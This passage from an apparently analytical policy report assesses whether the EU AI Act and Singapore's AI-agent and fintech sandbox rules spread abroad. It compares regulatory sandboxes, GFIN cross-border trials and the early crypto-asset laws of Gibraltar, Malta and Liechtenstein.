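Some scholars accept that the Act will spread but don't welcome it. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, found the five conditions at least partly present for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but they worry about the spread of the Act's approach to risk. The EU's powers to legislate on AI come mainly from its single market, so it wrote the Act as a product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That approach suits a faulty brake but handles harms to rights badly when they build up gradually. If a thousand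 employers used hiring agents that each rejected slightly too many women, each system might not look very dangerous on its own.

Firms and governments elsewhere might then treat conformity with the Act as proof that a system respects people's rights. Almada and Radu add that the EU pressed for its approach in negotiations on a Council of Europe convention on AI that could have filled the gap. Their argument is stronger for companies than for governments because, as they acknowledge, governments can add protections of their own.

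Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU AI Act will set a world standard. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. His first main reason is that AI applications are "far from non-divisible", because a developer can tailor them to each country and swap one model for another. His second is that the Act is hard to copy, because it mostly lays down procedures and leaves the detailed standards for later.

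Crum's description fits recent events better than a simple Brussels effect does. The EU has already amended its own Act, for instance. But his theory is harder to disprove, since it is consistent with governments either converging or staying apart. It is more convincing for applications than for the underlying models, which are expensive to build and come from far fewer companies.

### Who has copied the Act?

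Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, reviewed other countries' AI laws and found that few resembled the EU AI Act. Peru had laws that echoed the Act, and Canada and Brazil were working on similar bills. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland and Singapore had chosen lighter approaches. The Canadian bill died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) also cites Colorado, whose law American lawyers describe as influenced by the EU's.

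| Jurisdiction | Law or bill | What it shares with the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Is adopting the Act itself | Everything | Norway has a treaty with the EU that brings it into the single market |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | A category of "high-impact" AI and transparency duties | No compulsory outside audit, and fines of at most about €21,000 |
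| Japan | AI law of May 2025 | Little beyond general aims | No penalties |
| Colorado | Law of 2024, postponed before it took effect | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Mainly about discrimination |
| Brazil | Bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 | Risk categories | More emphasis on individual rights |

South Korea is the most useful case because it is a rich country with large AI companies and a binding law. CEPA reports that developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry and can choose whether to seek outside certification. The EU can fine a firm up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. A South Korean fine of €21,000 would hardly affect a large supplier's decision to stay or leave, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korea has adapted the EU's categories and made some of them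 binding, but the cost to firms is far lower than in the EU.

Norway copied the whole Act, but under a treaty, so its case isn't evidence of the market's pull. Switzerland is the better test among small states. It is surrounded by the EU and its exporters depend on the bloc, yet it declined to copy the Act. It plans limited changes to existing laws to carry out the Council of Europe's convention, while staying compatible enough with EU rules to protect its firms.

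Bologa's list now looks too short, since Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, and Kazakhstan's, signed in November 2025, both sort AI systems by risk. But sorting by risk is an old regulatory method, and Almada notes that the EU was also influenced from outside, since its definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's. Governments not bound to the EU by treaty have mostly borrowed the Act's vocabulary and left out its heaviest duties.

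Almada gives two kinds of reason. One is friction, such as a shortage of officials who could apply such a technical law. The other is resistance from companies that find the rules burdensome or governments that want to set their own. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a related change. Many governments now want AI models trained on their own languages and built by domestic companies, so they treat AI as industrial policy, which few did with social media.

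### The EU's delay as evidence

Sceptics can cite the postponement of the high-risk duties as a failure of strictness, a condition that depends on political will. Crum reported as early as August 2025 that pressure from Washington and from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider a pause. The delay also leaves other governments without a working example, since nobody can learn how the hiring rules perform until 2028 at the earliest. *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, from the think tank Centre for European Reform, blames lawmakers for relying on the effect when they should have been writing better laws.

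Defenders can reply that companies don't lobby against rules they can ignore. But the lobbying shows only that the Act would cost them money in Europe, which is reason enough to lobby even if they never meant to apply the rules elsewhere. A better reply is that the duties on general-purpose models, which firms would find hardest to confine to Europe, became enforceable in August 2026 as planned. If those duties have no visible effect outside the EU within a few years, the delay won't explain it.

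### The cost to poorer countries

ITIF calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that poorer countries adopt costly laws to keep their access to the EU, though they have no say in how the EU writes its rules. Kenya borrowed heavily from the GDPR with EU support, but when ITIF reported in early 2026, the Commission had not declared its law adequate, nor that of any other country in sub-Saharan Africa.

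The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but the economic evidence is weaker. ITIF cites a study that attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data flows, but the GDPR applied only from May 2018, and Kenya's law dates from 2019. Poorer countries also have less reason to copy the AI Act, since they would gain no equivalent of a GDPR adequacy decision. The greater risk is probably a law that looks strict but has no effect. CEPA reports doubts that Peru has enough oversight to make its AI laws work.

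A separate objection, in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), is that a theory about how rules spread has become a claim that European rules deserve to spread. Bradford's 2014 article expressly leaves aside whether strict rules are desirable, but European officials have been less careful to separate the two questions. The objection also matters for Singapore, because a rule may spread easily only because it costs little to follow.

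### Can firms split AI agents by market?

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) assumes that firms will standardise on the strictest regime. For agents, whether they do depends on which part of the system a duty affects. A developer usually trains one model and serves it to customers worldwide. In a master's thesis, *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gmeiner (2026) points out that a developer could train a separate model for Europe, but keeping one is much cheaper. Smaller suppliers have even less choice because, as Almada and Radu explain, most build on models from a few large companies.

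The software around the model is different because a supplier can let each customer decide which tools an agent uses, how much it can spend and when it must ask a person. The table gives an estimate of how easily firms could split each duty.

| Duty | Where firms carry it out | Cost of splitting by market | Likely reach of a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | In the model | Very high | Worldwide |
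| Give agents an identity that other firms can check | In a shared protocol | High, since both sides must use it | Wherever the firms' agents deal with each other |
| Be able to record every action | In the agent software | Moderate | Probably worldwide, as a feature |
| Keep the records for a set time | In the customer's settings | Low | Local |
| Limit tools and payments | In the customer's settings | Low | Local |
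| Have a person approve risky actions | In the settings, plus staff time | Low | Local |
| Tell users that they are dealing with an AI | In the chat window | Low | Local, unless users elsewhere come to expect it |

Siegmann and Anderljung make a similar distinction when they ask whether compliance requires "early forking", a change so early in development that the firm has to maintain two products from then on. Testing a model falls into that group, but a refund limit does not, because it is a number on a settings page.

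Suppose one country where the retailer sells requires a person to approve every refund above $50, and the retailer receives 80 such requests there each day. At three minutes each, approvals take four hours of staff time a day, which costs $100 at $25 an hour, or $36,500 a year. Applying the rule in five other countries with as many requests each would cost another $182,500 a year, while leaving the approval step off there would take an employee a few minutes. The retailer would keep the rule local unless it expected approvals in the other countries to prevent at least that much fraud.

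A strict rule could still have some effect in the other countries. Once the supplier builds the approval step for the strict country, every customer has it. If the supplier also switches the step on by default, customers who never change the settings will follow the rule without knowing where it came from. Suppliers' default settings therefore have considerable influence, and are worth watching to measure how far an agent rule has spread.

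The AI Act's duties on model makers are therefore more likely to spread abroad than its duties on firms that use AI. By the same reasoning, most of the advice from Singapore's IMDA is less likely to spread, because it concerns permissions, approvals and other settings that a customer can change. Agent identity is the main exception, but a government would have to work through technical standards to influence it across borders.

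### Singapore and the five conditions

| Condition | Does Singapore meet it for AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Large market | No, with 0.5% of world GDP |
| Regulatory capacity | Partly: it has the expertise, but its framework carries no sanctions |
| Strict rules | No, by choice |
| Targets that can't easily leave | Partly: consumers stay, but offices and capital can move |
| Products that firms can't cheaply split | Partly: it depends on the duty, as it does for the EU |

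Singapore's wealth suggests that it has strong regulatory capacity, which Bradford associates with wealth per person more than with total GDP. Singapore's GDP per person is about $108,000, roughly double the EU's. Its lack of strict rules is a political choice that it could reverse. While the framework remains voluntary, a supplier can ignore it and keep its $1 million profit in Singapore, so neither of the firm's two tests applies.

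Market size is the one condition of the theory that Singapore can't change. If it made human approval and secure logging compulsory, the supplier in the example would leave. If it required only the identity rule, the supplier would stay and probably apply the rule everywhere. Under the theory, Singapore therefore has some influence through its market, but only with rules that cost firms very little.

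Many companies run their Asian business from Singapore, which might make up for its small number of customers, depending on what a rule covers. If a rule covers only agents that serve people in Singapore, a supplier can stop selling there and keep its regional office, so the office gives the government no extra power.

A rule could instead cover everything that the Singapore office runs, including agents that serve customers in Jakarta or Bangkok. If moving the office would cost the supplier $15 million, or $3 million a year over five years, the supplier would accept a rule costing up to $3 million a year rather than move. That is three times what it would pay to keep its Singaporean customers, but only half the $6 million fixed cost of the approval and logging features.

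Regional offices can also move, and Bradford warns that mobile targets are hard to regulate. She contrasts consumers, who stay, with companies choosing where to incorporate and shipowners choosing a flag. A government that used the regional offices it hosts as leverage would give firms a reason to open the next one in Hong Kong or Dubai. A regional office often applies policies set by a head office in New York or London, so changing the office's rules may not change the company's.

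Being a hub probably helps Singapore more when firms want to follow its rules. Bradford notes that some companies list their shares on a demanding stock exchange because it reassures investors. Similarly, a software firm might follow Singapore's framework across Asia to reassure corporate customers, at least while the cost is low. Banks have a stronger reason, because they need a licence from MAS and can't move a licensed business as quickly as a sales team. If MAS made rules for agents that covered transactions handled in Singapore for banks' foreign customers, those rules would reach other countries even though Singapore's market is small.

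## What the fintech sandbox record shows

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) opened a regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and dozens of countries now have one. Singapore influenced sandboxes in small ways, but the dates don't support crediting it with inventing them, as some accounts do, or concluding from their spread that it can set a pattern for the rest of the world.

### How the MAS sandbox works

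A bank in Singapore can launch a new product without asking MAS, as long as it has done its checks and the product breaks no rule. MAS's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016) cover cases where it is unclear whether a product breaks a rule, or where a start-up can't yet afford to meet every licensing requirement. They allow MAS to suspend particular requirements for a firm during its test.

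To enter the sandbox, a firm has to show that its service uses new technology, or existing technology in a new way, and that customers or the industry would benefit. It must already have tested the service in a laboratory and assessed the main risks. It should intend to launch more widely in Singapore or, if that isn't commercially viable, contribute to the country in another way, such as continuing development there. The application needs test scenarios with measurable targets, limits on the test and a plan for ending it.

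MAS decides case by case which rules to relax. It will consider suspending requirements on minimum capital, liquid assets, management experience and track record, as well as its guidelines on technology risk and outsourcing. It will not relax its rules on the handling of customers' money, the confidentiality of their information, money laundering, or the honesty of the people in charge.

Suppose a start-up wants to sell an AI agent that pays household bills, but it could not get an ordinary licence because it has little capital and no track record. MAS might let it run a six-month test with 500 customers, each keeping at most $1,000 in the service. Applicants have to estimate the worst that could happen, and here customers could directly lose at most $500,000. The start-up would have to tell customers that the service was in a sandbox, explain the main risks and get each customer to acknowledge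 them.

The start-up would also have to apply at least a month before making any material change. This rule suits a payment app better than an AI agent, whose supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. If a new model counted as a material change, the start-up would have to keep running the old one until MAS had reviewed the replacement.

When the test ends, the suspended rules apply again. The start-up can expand only if both it and MAS are satisfied with the results and it can meet every requirement, including the capital requirement it couldn't meet at the start. MAS can stop a test early if the start-up breaks a condition, or if a flaw creates risks to customers that outweigh the service's benefits and the start-up can't fix it in time.

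MAS designed each of these sandboxes individually, which takes time, so it added Sandbox Express, which offers ready-made conditions for certain activities, such as insurance broking. The Singapore law firm Allen & Gledhill (2019) dates the addition to 7 August 2019. MAS's *Consultation Paper on Sandbox Express* (2018) limited it to services whose risks are low or well understood. Under MAS's *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2020), applicants get a decision within 21 days, unless MAS finds the case too complex and moves it to the ordinary sandbox.

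Sandbox Plus followed on 1 January 2022, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Enhances FinTech Regulatory Sandbox with Sandbox Plus*. It admits early adopters of a technology as well as the first firm to use it, and combines the application with a grant.

### Nineteen firms in nine years

Few firms have entered the sandbox. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question* (2025) that it had accepted 19 firms since 2016. Fifteen had graduated and obtained licences, and one of those had since closed. Gan did not say whether the remaining four firms were still testing or had dropped out. MAS typically took about three months to decide on an application, including the time applicants spent answering its questions. Singapore has well over a thousand fintech firms, so nearly all of them reached the market without the sandbox.

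Sandbox Plus had approved no applicants. MAS explained that most of them were proposing technologies that already existed in Singapore. This is odd because the scheme was meant to welcome early adopters.

Many applicants did not need a sandbox. OpenGov Asia, a news site on public-sector technology, reported Ong Ye Kung, then a minister and MAS board member, as saying that MAS had received more than 30 applications and told half of the firms they could launch without one. Applying was therefore partly a way to get an answer from the regulator, which was useful but which an enquiry desk could also have provided.

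The UK's sandbox is the natural comparison. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, ran it in seven rounds and then opened it to applications all year. The table uses figures from the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) and omits the first three months of 2024, which the FCA did not report separately.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
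|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rounds, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last round, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some of the latest applications may still be waiting for a decision, so the last percentage could rise. The FCA accepted at least 202 firms in total, more than ten times as many as MAS, but both accepted about three firms per million people.

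The British figures also show that a sandbox depends heavily on how the regulator runs it. The FCA accepted a third of applicants in its first five years and almost none in the next eighteen months, although the sandbox officially stayed open.

### Who had the idea

The FCA published its proposal for a regulatory sandbox in November 2015. Several Asian regulators acted within a year.

| Date | Regulator | Step |
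|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | UK | The FCA proposes a sandbox |
| 6 June 2016 | Singapore | MAS publishes a draft for comment |
| July 2016 | UK | The FCA's first round of applications closes |
| September 2016 | Hong Kong | The Hong Kong Monetary Authority opens a sandbox for banks |
| October 2016 | Malaysia | The central bank issues its sandbox framework |
| 16 November 2016 | Singapore | MAS publishes its final guidelines |

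The Singapore dates come from Conventus Law (2016), a legal news site, and from the guidelines. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted in *Singapore FinTech regulatory sandbox open for applications* that the UK, Malaysia and Hong Kong had already introduced sandboxes when MAS finished the guidelines. Part of the confusion may come from treating the June draft as the launch, as OpenGov Asia does. Counting from the draft puts Singapore ahead of Hong Kong and Malaysia but seven months behind the UK.

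Singapore therefore can't take credit for the idea. Hong Kong and Malaysia, the earliest of its neighbours to adopt sandboxes, committed themselves before MAS had any results, so Singapore can't have persuaded them by proving that a sandbox could work in Asia. More likely, all three were reacting to the UK, and Hong Kong and Singapore, which compete to be Asia's main financial centre, were watching each other. Governments that opened sandboxes in 2018 or later could have learned from Singapore, but by then they could also have learned from the UK, which had far more firms to report on.

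The claim about design is the strongest, and Brunei provides the best evidence for it. Some of the wording in *Guidelines on FinTech Regulatory Sandbox*, issued by Brunei's central bank (BDCB), closely matches the MAS guidelines. Both use the term "sandbox entity" for an admitted firm, make it responsible for "deploying and operating", and then require full compliance after a successful experiment. Brunei first issued its guidelines in early 2017, a few months after Singapore, and its currency is pegged to the Singapore dollar. Two regulators could independently choose to relax capital rules, but they are very unlikely to arrive independently at the same sequence of phrases.

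Brunei has since adapted the text it borrowed, revising it several times, most recently in May 2026. But it has fewer than half a million people and unusually close financial ties to Singapore, so it is about the easiest case for Singaporean influence.

Other design choices came from elsewhere. Asia Law Network's *FinTech is on the rise globally* compares the 2016 drafts and notes that Australia proposed fixed limits, such as a maximum of 100 retail clients, while MAS left limits to be decided for each application. Three years later, Sandbox Express moved Singapore towards Australia's approach. MAS may have taken the idea from Australia or simply found individual designs too slow, but either way influence did not run only outwards from Singapore.

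### How far sandboxes spread

In 2020 the World Bank's *Key Data from Regulatory Sandboxes across the Globe* counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions. Sandboxes had spread quickly for a regulatory instrument only five years old, and no government had to be pressured into adopting them.

The count measures how many regulators announced a sandbox, and an announcement is near the shallow end of the five levels of adoption. Sandbox Plus would count as a sandbox in any such survey, although MAS had admitted no firms to it. The FCA's sandbox would have counted the same in 2019, when it accepted 29 firms from one round, as in 2022, when it was accepting hardly any.

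Some regulators seem to have adopted sandboxes without a clear need. *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance, found that about a quarter had launched one without first assessing feasibility, demand or likely outcomes. It also concluded that regulators could answer most of firms' questions without a live test, and often more cheaply. Ong's figure for Singapore is consistent with this.

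This pattern looks more like emulation than learning. By announcing a sandbox, a government signals to investors and start-ups that the country is modern and open for business, even if no firm is ever admitted. Guidance on AI agents could spread for the same reason. A government that wants to look prepared for agents can publish a framework in a few months, and a survey would count it alongside frameworks that firms actually use.

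### What a sandbox does for firms

The strongest evidence that a sandbox helps the firms inside it comes from the UK. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examines how much capital fintech firms raised before and after entering the FCA's scheme. After entry, firms raised 15% more than firms that had not entered, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, so a 20% chance of finding an investor would become about 30%.

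The FCA may choose promising firms that investors would have backed anyway. Cornelli and colleagues tested this by comparing entrants with similar firms that never entered, and early entrants with later ones. Both comparisons gave similar results. The second is more convincing because the FCA accepted both groups, which differ mainly in when they entered. But it can't rule out that firms apply just when their business is taking off, which would make the sandbox look more effective than it was.

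They suggest that the sandbox works by reducing investors' doubts about a firm and by cutting its regulatory costs. If so, a copy should be less effective where the regulator is little known or investors are scarce. Brunei, for example, could copy the wording of MAS's rules but would still lack London's venture capital. The result is also weak evidence about a country's fintech industry as a whole, since some of the extra money may have been diverted from firms outside the sandbox.

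There is nothing comparable for Singapore. Fifteen licences from 19 entrants is a high success rate, but MAS had already screened applicants for their ability to launch, and nobody knows how many would have obtained a licence without the sandbox. EDB, the Singapore government's investment promotion agency, credits regular contact with MAS and clear limits with helping ADDX, a platform for trading private investments, issue a security using a blockchain. This is a success story from an agency whose job is to attract companies, so it shows what the sandbox can do at its best.

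Other critics object to relaxing the rules at all. In 2018 Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, dismissed the idea, saying "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." The reply is that MAS keeps the rules on customers' money and limits the size of the test. These safeguards address theft better than failure, because a firm with less capital has less to pay out when something goes wrong, and acknowledging the risk doesn't make customers better able to bear it.

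Which rules MAS may relax matters even more for AI agents. It can suspend its guidelines on technology risk, the rules most relevant to whether an attacker could take over the bill-paying agent. Suspending the capital rule for that start-up would be a reasonable experiment, but suspending the security guidance would remove the protection its customers needed most, although MAS could refuse to do so.

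A sandbox can also be unfair to competitors, because a firm inside it avoids costs that a rival with a similar product has to pay. A regulator that has publicly backed a firm may also be reluctant to shut it down. MAS limits the advantage by ending the regulatory relief on a fixed date and publishing the name of each firm it admits. But MAS also promotes Singapore's financial centre, and it asks applicants how they will contribute to the country. A foreign regulator would have reason to consider this when deciding whether to rely on MAS's judgement.

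### Trials in more than one country

A sandbox would be much more useful to a small state if a test in one country counted in others. In early 2018 the FCA proposed a "global sandbox", which led to the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), a group of financial regulators. According to the FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)*, it has grown from 12 members to more than 70 organisations. MAS was a founding member. The network held two rounds of joint trials.

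| | Pilot, 2019 | Second round, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators taking part | 17 | 23 |
| Firms applying | 44 | 38 |
| Firms that began planning a test | 8 | 9 |
| Firms that ran a live test | 0 | 2 |

GFIN could not override national law, so each firm in the pilot had to apply separately to each regulator (Simmons & Simmons, *Formal launch of Global Financial Innovation Network and cross border testing pilot*, 2019). GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) reports that the average firm filed four to six applications and at least one filed 14. None of the eight firms that reached the planning stage produced a plan that satisfied every regulator involved. Some were not ready to test. Others, especially firms selling compliance software, could not find the licensed financial partner that a foreign regulator required.

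For the second round, GFIN created one application form and gave each firm a lead regulator as its single point of contact. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) reports that these changes greatly reduced paperwork. But each regulator still applied its own entry criteria, and a firm had to meet all of them. For example, some regulators accepted firms without a licence and others did not.

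Much of the failure rate comes from needing several approvals. If each regulator accepts a third of applicants, as the FCA did in its first seven rounds, and they decide independently, a firm that needs three approvals has a 1 in 27 chance of getting them all. The true odds should be better, because decisions aren't independent and a strong firm tends to impress every regulator. In the second multi-regulator round, 2 of 38 firms succeeded, or about 1 in 19.

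Neither successful test involved much that needed a regulator's approval. Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, tested software that searches corporate filings for signs of trouble. Its regulators were the securities commissions of Ontario, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec, so the test stayed within Canada. BR-AG, a Polish company, tested templates for sustainability reporting. The Bank of Lithuania led that test, with regulators from Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Bermuda. Small jurisdictions did the most to bring about this trial, the only truly international one, but it put no customer's money at risk.

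Firms wanted access to Singapore. In the second round, MAS and the FCA each received about 30 applications, ahead of Hong Kong with 26, Abu Dhabi with 20 and Dubai with 18. Singapore, with six million people, attracted about as much interest as the UK, with nearly seventy million, presumably because firms see it as a way into Asia. However, neither of the two live tests included Singapore.

### Copying a procedure and recognising an approval

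Suppose the bill-paying start-up graduates from Singapore's sandbox and wants to expand to Hong Kong. Hong Kong's regulator could copy MAS's guidelines without anyone's permission. It would keep full control over which firms it admitted, and could change the guidelines or close the scheme if it went badly.

Recognising the start-up's Singapore licence is a much bigger commitment. Hong Kong officials would have to trust that MAS had checked the firm properly and would go on checking it. If the agent then sent Hong Kong customers' money to a fraudster, those officials would have to answer for a decision made in another country. In most places the regulator could not recognise a foreign licence on its own, because the law requires a local one and the legislature would have to change it. Recognition also has to be negotiated, since Hong Kong would want MAS to accept its licences in return.

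Inside the EU, a bank licensed in one member state can operate in others. This mutual recognition works because the members share most of the relevant rules and a court that can settle disputes. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN) told firms from the start that it was not trying to harmonise regulation. That made it easy for regulators to join, but it also made the process hard for firms to get through.

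### The AI Act's sandboxes

The EU now requires its member states to offer a version of the sandbox for AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* states that, under the amended AI Act, each member state must have at least one national AI sandbox operating by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was a year earlier. The AI Office may also open a sandbox at EU level. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that start-ups and smaller companies will have priority in the EU-level sandbox.

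The EU-level sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises, so a small supplier using someone else's model would normally go to a national authority.

In Singapore's sandbox, MAS suspends rules for a time, while the AI Act's sandboxes leave the rules in place. A firm that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaching the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people. It also receives a report on the test, which it can later use as evidence of compliance.

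Timing may limit how useful this is for high-risk systems. The duties for Agent B, the retailer's recruitment agent, begin on 2 December 2027, four months after the deadline for opening the sandboxes. If a national authority opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and took as long as MAS does to process applications, Agent B's supplier would have about a month to test before the duties began. Countries that open their sandboxes earlier will give their firms an advantage.

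The Act also addresses the problem GFIN couldn't solve, the lack of recognition between jurisdictions. It directs the Commission to set common rules so that taking part in one member state's sandbox has the same legal effect across the Union. A supplier could then test in Estonia and rely on the result in Germany. Because a small member state like Estonia applies the same law as Germany, it can offer suppliers recognition that MAS can't.

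It also means that the number of AI sandboxes will rise by about 27 for reasons that have little to do with learning from results. Any later survey will have to separate governments that chose a sandbox from those legally required to have one.

### How far the comparison with agent rules goes

The sandbox spread quickly because a single regulator can run one on its own. Setting one up takes some officials, a set of guidelines and perhaps a small change in the law. Firms elsewhere don't have to do anything, and neighbouring countries don't have to agree. Rules for agents, by contrast, require firms to act wherever they operate, such as by limiting what an agent can spend or recording everything it does, and companies that never applied to take part have to pay for it.

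Parts of Singapore's work on agents do resemble a sandbox. IMDA's testing kits, its scheme for accrediting testers and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox are all procedures that another government could copy in a few months. Judging by Brunei's guidelines, nearby countries with close ties to Singapore would probably copy first, and Singapore's wording could well appear in their agent guidance.

The comparison is weaker for the framework itself. Firms apply to a sandbox because the regulator can relax strict rules that apply outside it. MAS has licensing rules it can relax, so it could run a worthwhile sandbox for payment agents. IMDA can't offer similar relief for Agent A, the retailer's refund agent, because its framework imposes nothing that a firm would want suspended. A government that copied both the framework and the idea of a sandbox for agents would have a testing service, which might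 be useful, but firms would have less reason to apply.

Agent identity is an even harder case. Two countries can run very different sandboxes without causing problems for either, but agents' identities work across borders only if the countries' identification methods are compatible. Governments would have to agree on a method and on whether to trust one another's registers of agents. GFIN's regulators agreed on an application form but kept their own criteria for deciding which firms to trust.

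## Small-state laws for crypto-assets and digital trade

Crypto-assets are a harder test of small states' influence than regulatory sandboxes, because researchers chose to study sandboxes after they had spread. Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people hold and trade on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept on many computers. Gibraltar, Malta and Liechtenstein regulated crypto-asset companies years before the EU wrote its own law.

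### Three early crypto laws

Gibraltar, a British territory of under 50,000 people, acted first. Since January 2018, it has required a licence for firms that use blockchain-type technology to store or transmit other people's assets. The local law firm Hassans, in Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026), calls this the first dedicated regime of its kind, although New York had licensed virtual-currency businesses since 2015. According to WatersTechnology's *Coinfloor Awaits Green Light from Gibraltar*, licensed firms had to follow nine principles and pay an annual fee. There are now ten principles, covering matters such as customer care and planning for an orderly closure, and firms work out the details themselves.

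Malta's government decided in 2017 that blockchain should become a new pillar of the economy. Christopher Buttigieg, head of supervision at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), told BusinessNow.mt that the regulator advised the government to supervise the companies it was attracting. Buttigieg and Cuyle (2025) note in *The Changing Dynamics of Crypto Regulation* that no international or regional standards existed at the time.

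Malta's Virtual Financial Assets Act of November 2018 required exchanges, brokers, portfolio managers and firms holding customers' tokens to have a licence. Anyone offering new tokens to the public had to register a white paper, a document describing the token and its risks. The Act also created the "VFA agent", an intermediary who introduced each applicant to the regulator and checked that its owners and managers were fit to run it.

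Few companies obtained a licence. The MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision* (2023) records that 180 had signed up for a one-year transition period, in which they only had to comply as best they could. By October 2019, 89 of them had declared that they were closing and 34 that they would apply for a licence. The MFSA issued warnings about the other 57, which the business registry later struck off. By June 2023, 15 firms had obtained a licence and 11 were active.

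The MFSA regards these numbers as proof that its standards kept out weak companies. It forced some applicants to withdraw over poor governance or weak controls on money laundering. But signing up cost little, so many of the 180 were probably never serious businesses. A Maltese licence also gave no right to operate in other EU countries, so it was less useful to companies whose customers mostly lived abroad.

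Malta also passed a law that let a new agency, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, certify "innovative technology arrangements", mainly blockchain software, after an independent auditor examined them. In 2019 it extended the scheme to AI. Certification was voluntary and did not allow firms to do anything they couldn't already do, so paying for an audit made sense only if customers wanted to see the certificate, and few firms seem to have applied.

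Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, took a broader approach in its 2020 law, which lets a token represent almost any right, including ownership of a painting or a watch. The law defines ten kinds of service provider, including the physical validator, which vouches for the link between a token and the object it represents. According to FMA Liechtenstein's *Token and TT Service Provider Act (TVTG)*, the regulator registers providers but acts only after a report or a tip-off, so their clients get less protection than those of a licensed financial firm. By the end of 2021, 18 businesses had registered for 39 services, according to *Liechtenstein Financial Centre 2022* (2022).

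| | Gibraltar | Malta | Liechtenstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2018 | November 2018 | January 2020 |
| What firms needed | Licence | Licence, or a registered white paper for new tokens | Registration |
| Supervision | Continuous, closer for riskier firms | Continuous, closer for riskier firms | Only after a report or tip-off |
| Take-up | A little over a dozen licensed by about 2021 | 15 licensed by June 2023 | 18 registered by the end of 2021 |
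| After the EU's law | Continues | Replaced | Continues for what the EU's law leaves out |

### The EU's own law

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied in full since 30 December 2024. Token issuers must publish a white paper, and exchanges and other service providers need authorisation from one member state's regulator. That authorisation is a "passport" to serve customers in all the others. According to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*, firms already operating legally under national law had up to 18 months to obtain it, though member states could shorten the period.

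MiCA replaced Malta's licensing regime. The MFSA had begun to align its rules with MiCA in 2023, and planned to abolish the VFA agent because MiCA had no such role. The certification scheme was separate, since MiCA regulates companies and token offers and has no system for certifying software.

Liechtenstein isn't in the EU, but MiCA applies there because the country belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the single market to some non-EU countries. Liechtenstein amended its own law several times so that it and MiCA cover different activities. This was possible partly because MiCA mostly doesn't cover property law, so Liechtenstein's law can still settle, for example, who owns a watch that a token represents when two people claim it.

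Gibraltar left the EU with the United Kingdom, so MiCA doesn't apply there. It has since extended its licensing to more kinds of firm. Hassans reports that the industry compared the two regimes and concluded that Gibraltar's coverage was sufficient. That conclusion is generous, because Gibraltar has no formal equivalent of MiCA's white paper rules and no full market abuse regime for crypto-assets. Even sufficient coverage would not give a Gibraltar firm a passport into the EU.

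### Did the EU borrow from Malta?

Some people in Malta see MiCA as a vindication. MFSA (2025) describes its 2018 framework as similar to MiCA, and Wesley Ellul calls the two "almost" identical in BusinessNow.mt's *EU's crypto regulation a moment of vindication for Malta*. If the EU had copied Malta, this would be an unusually deep case of small-state influence.

The official record supports a more modest claim, that Malta helped give the EU a reason to legislate. This is a real effect, but it is little evidence of where the content of the EU's rules came from. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2020), which set out the case for MiCA, treats Malta's law as part of the problem. Malta and Germany had compulsory rules for crypto-assets, France had optional ones, and many other member states said they would write their own laws if the EU did not act. The Commission worried that a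 company would then have to adjust its business to each country's rules. The assessment considered an EU regime that firms could choose to join and a compulsory one under which national regimes "would cease to apply". The EU later adopted the compulsory regime.

Buttigieg has a simple explanation for the resemblance. Malta based its law on existing EU rules for investment services, prospectuses and market abuse, and the Commission's proposal covered much the same ground for tokens. This is Galton's problem again, since both texts have a common source. White papers aren't evidence of borrowing either, because issuers already published them routinely, as the Commission noted.

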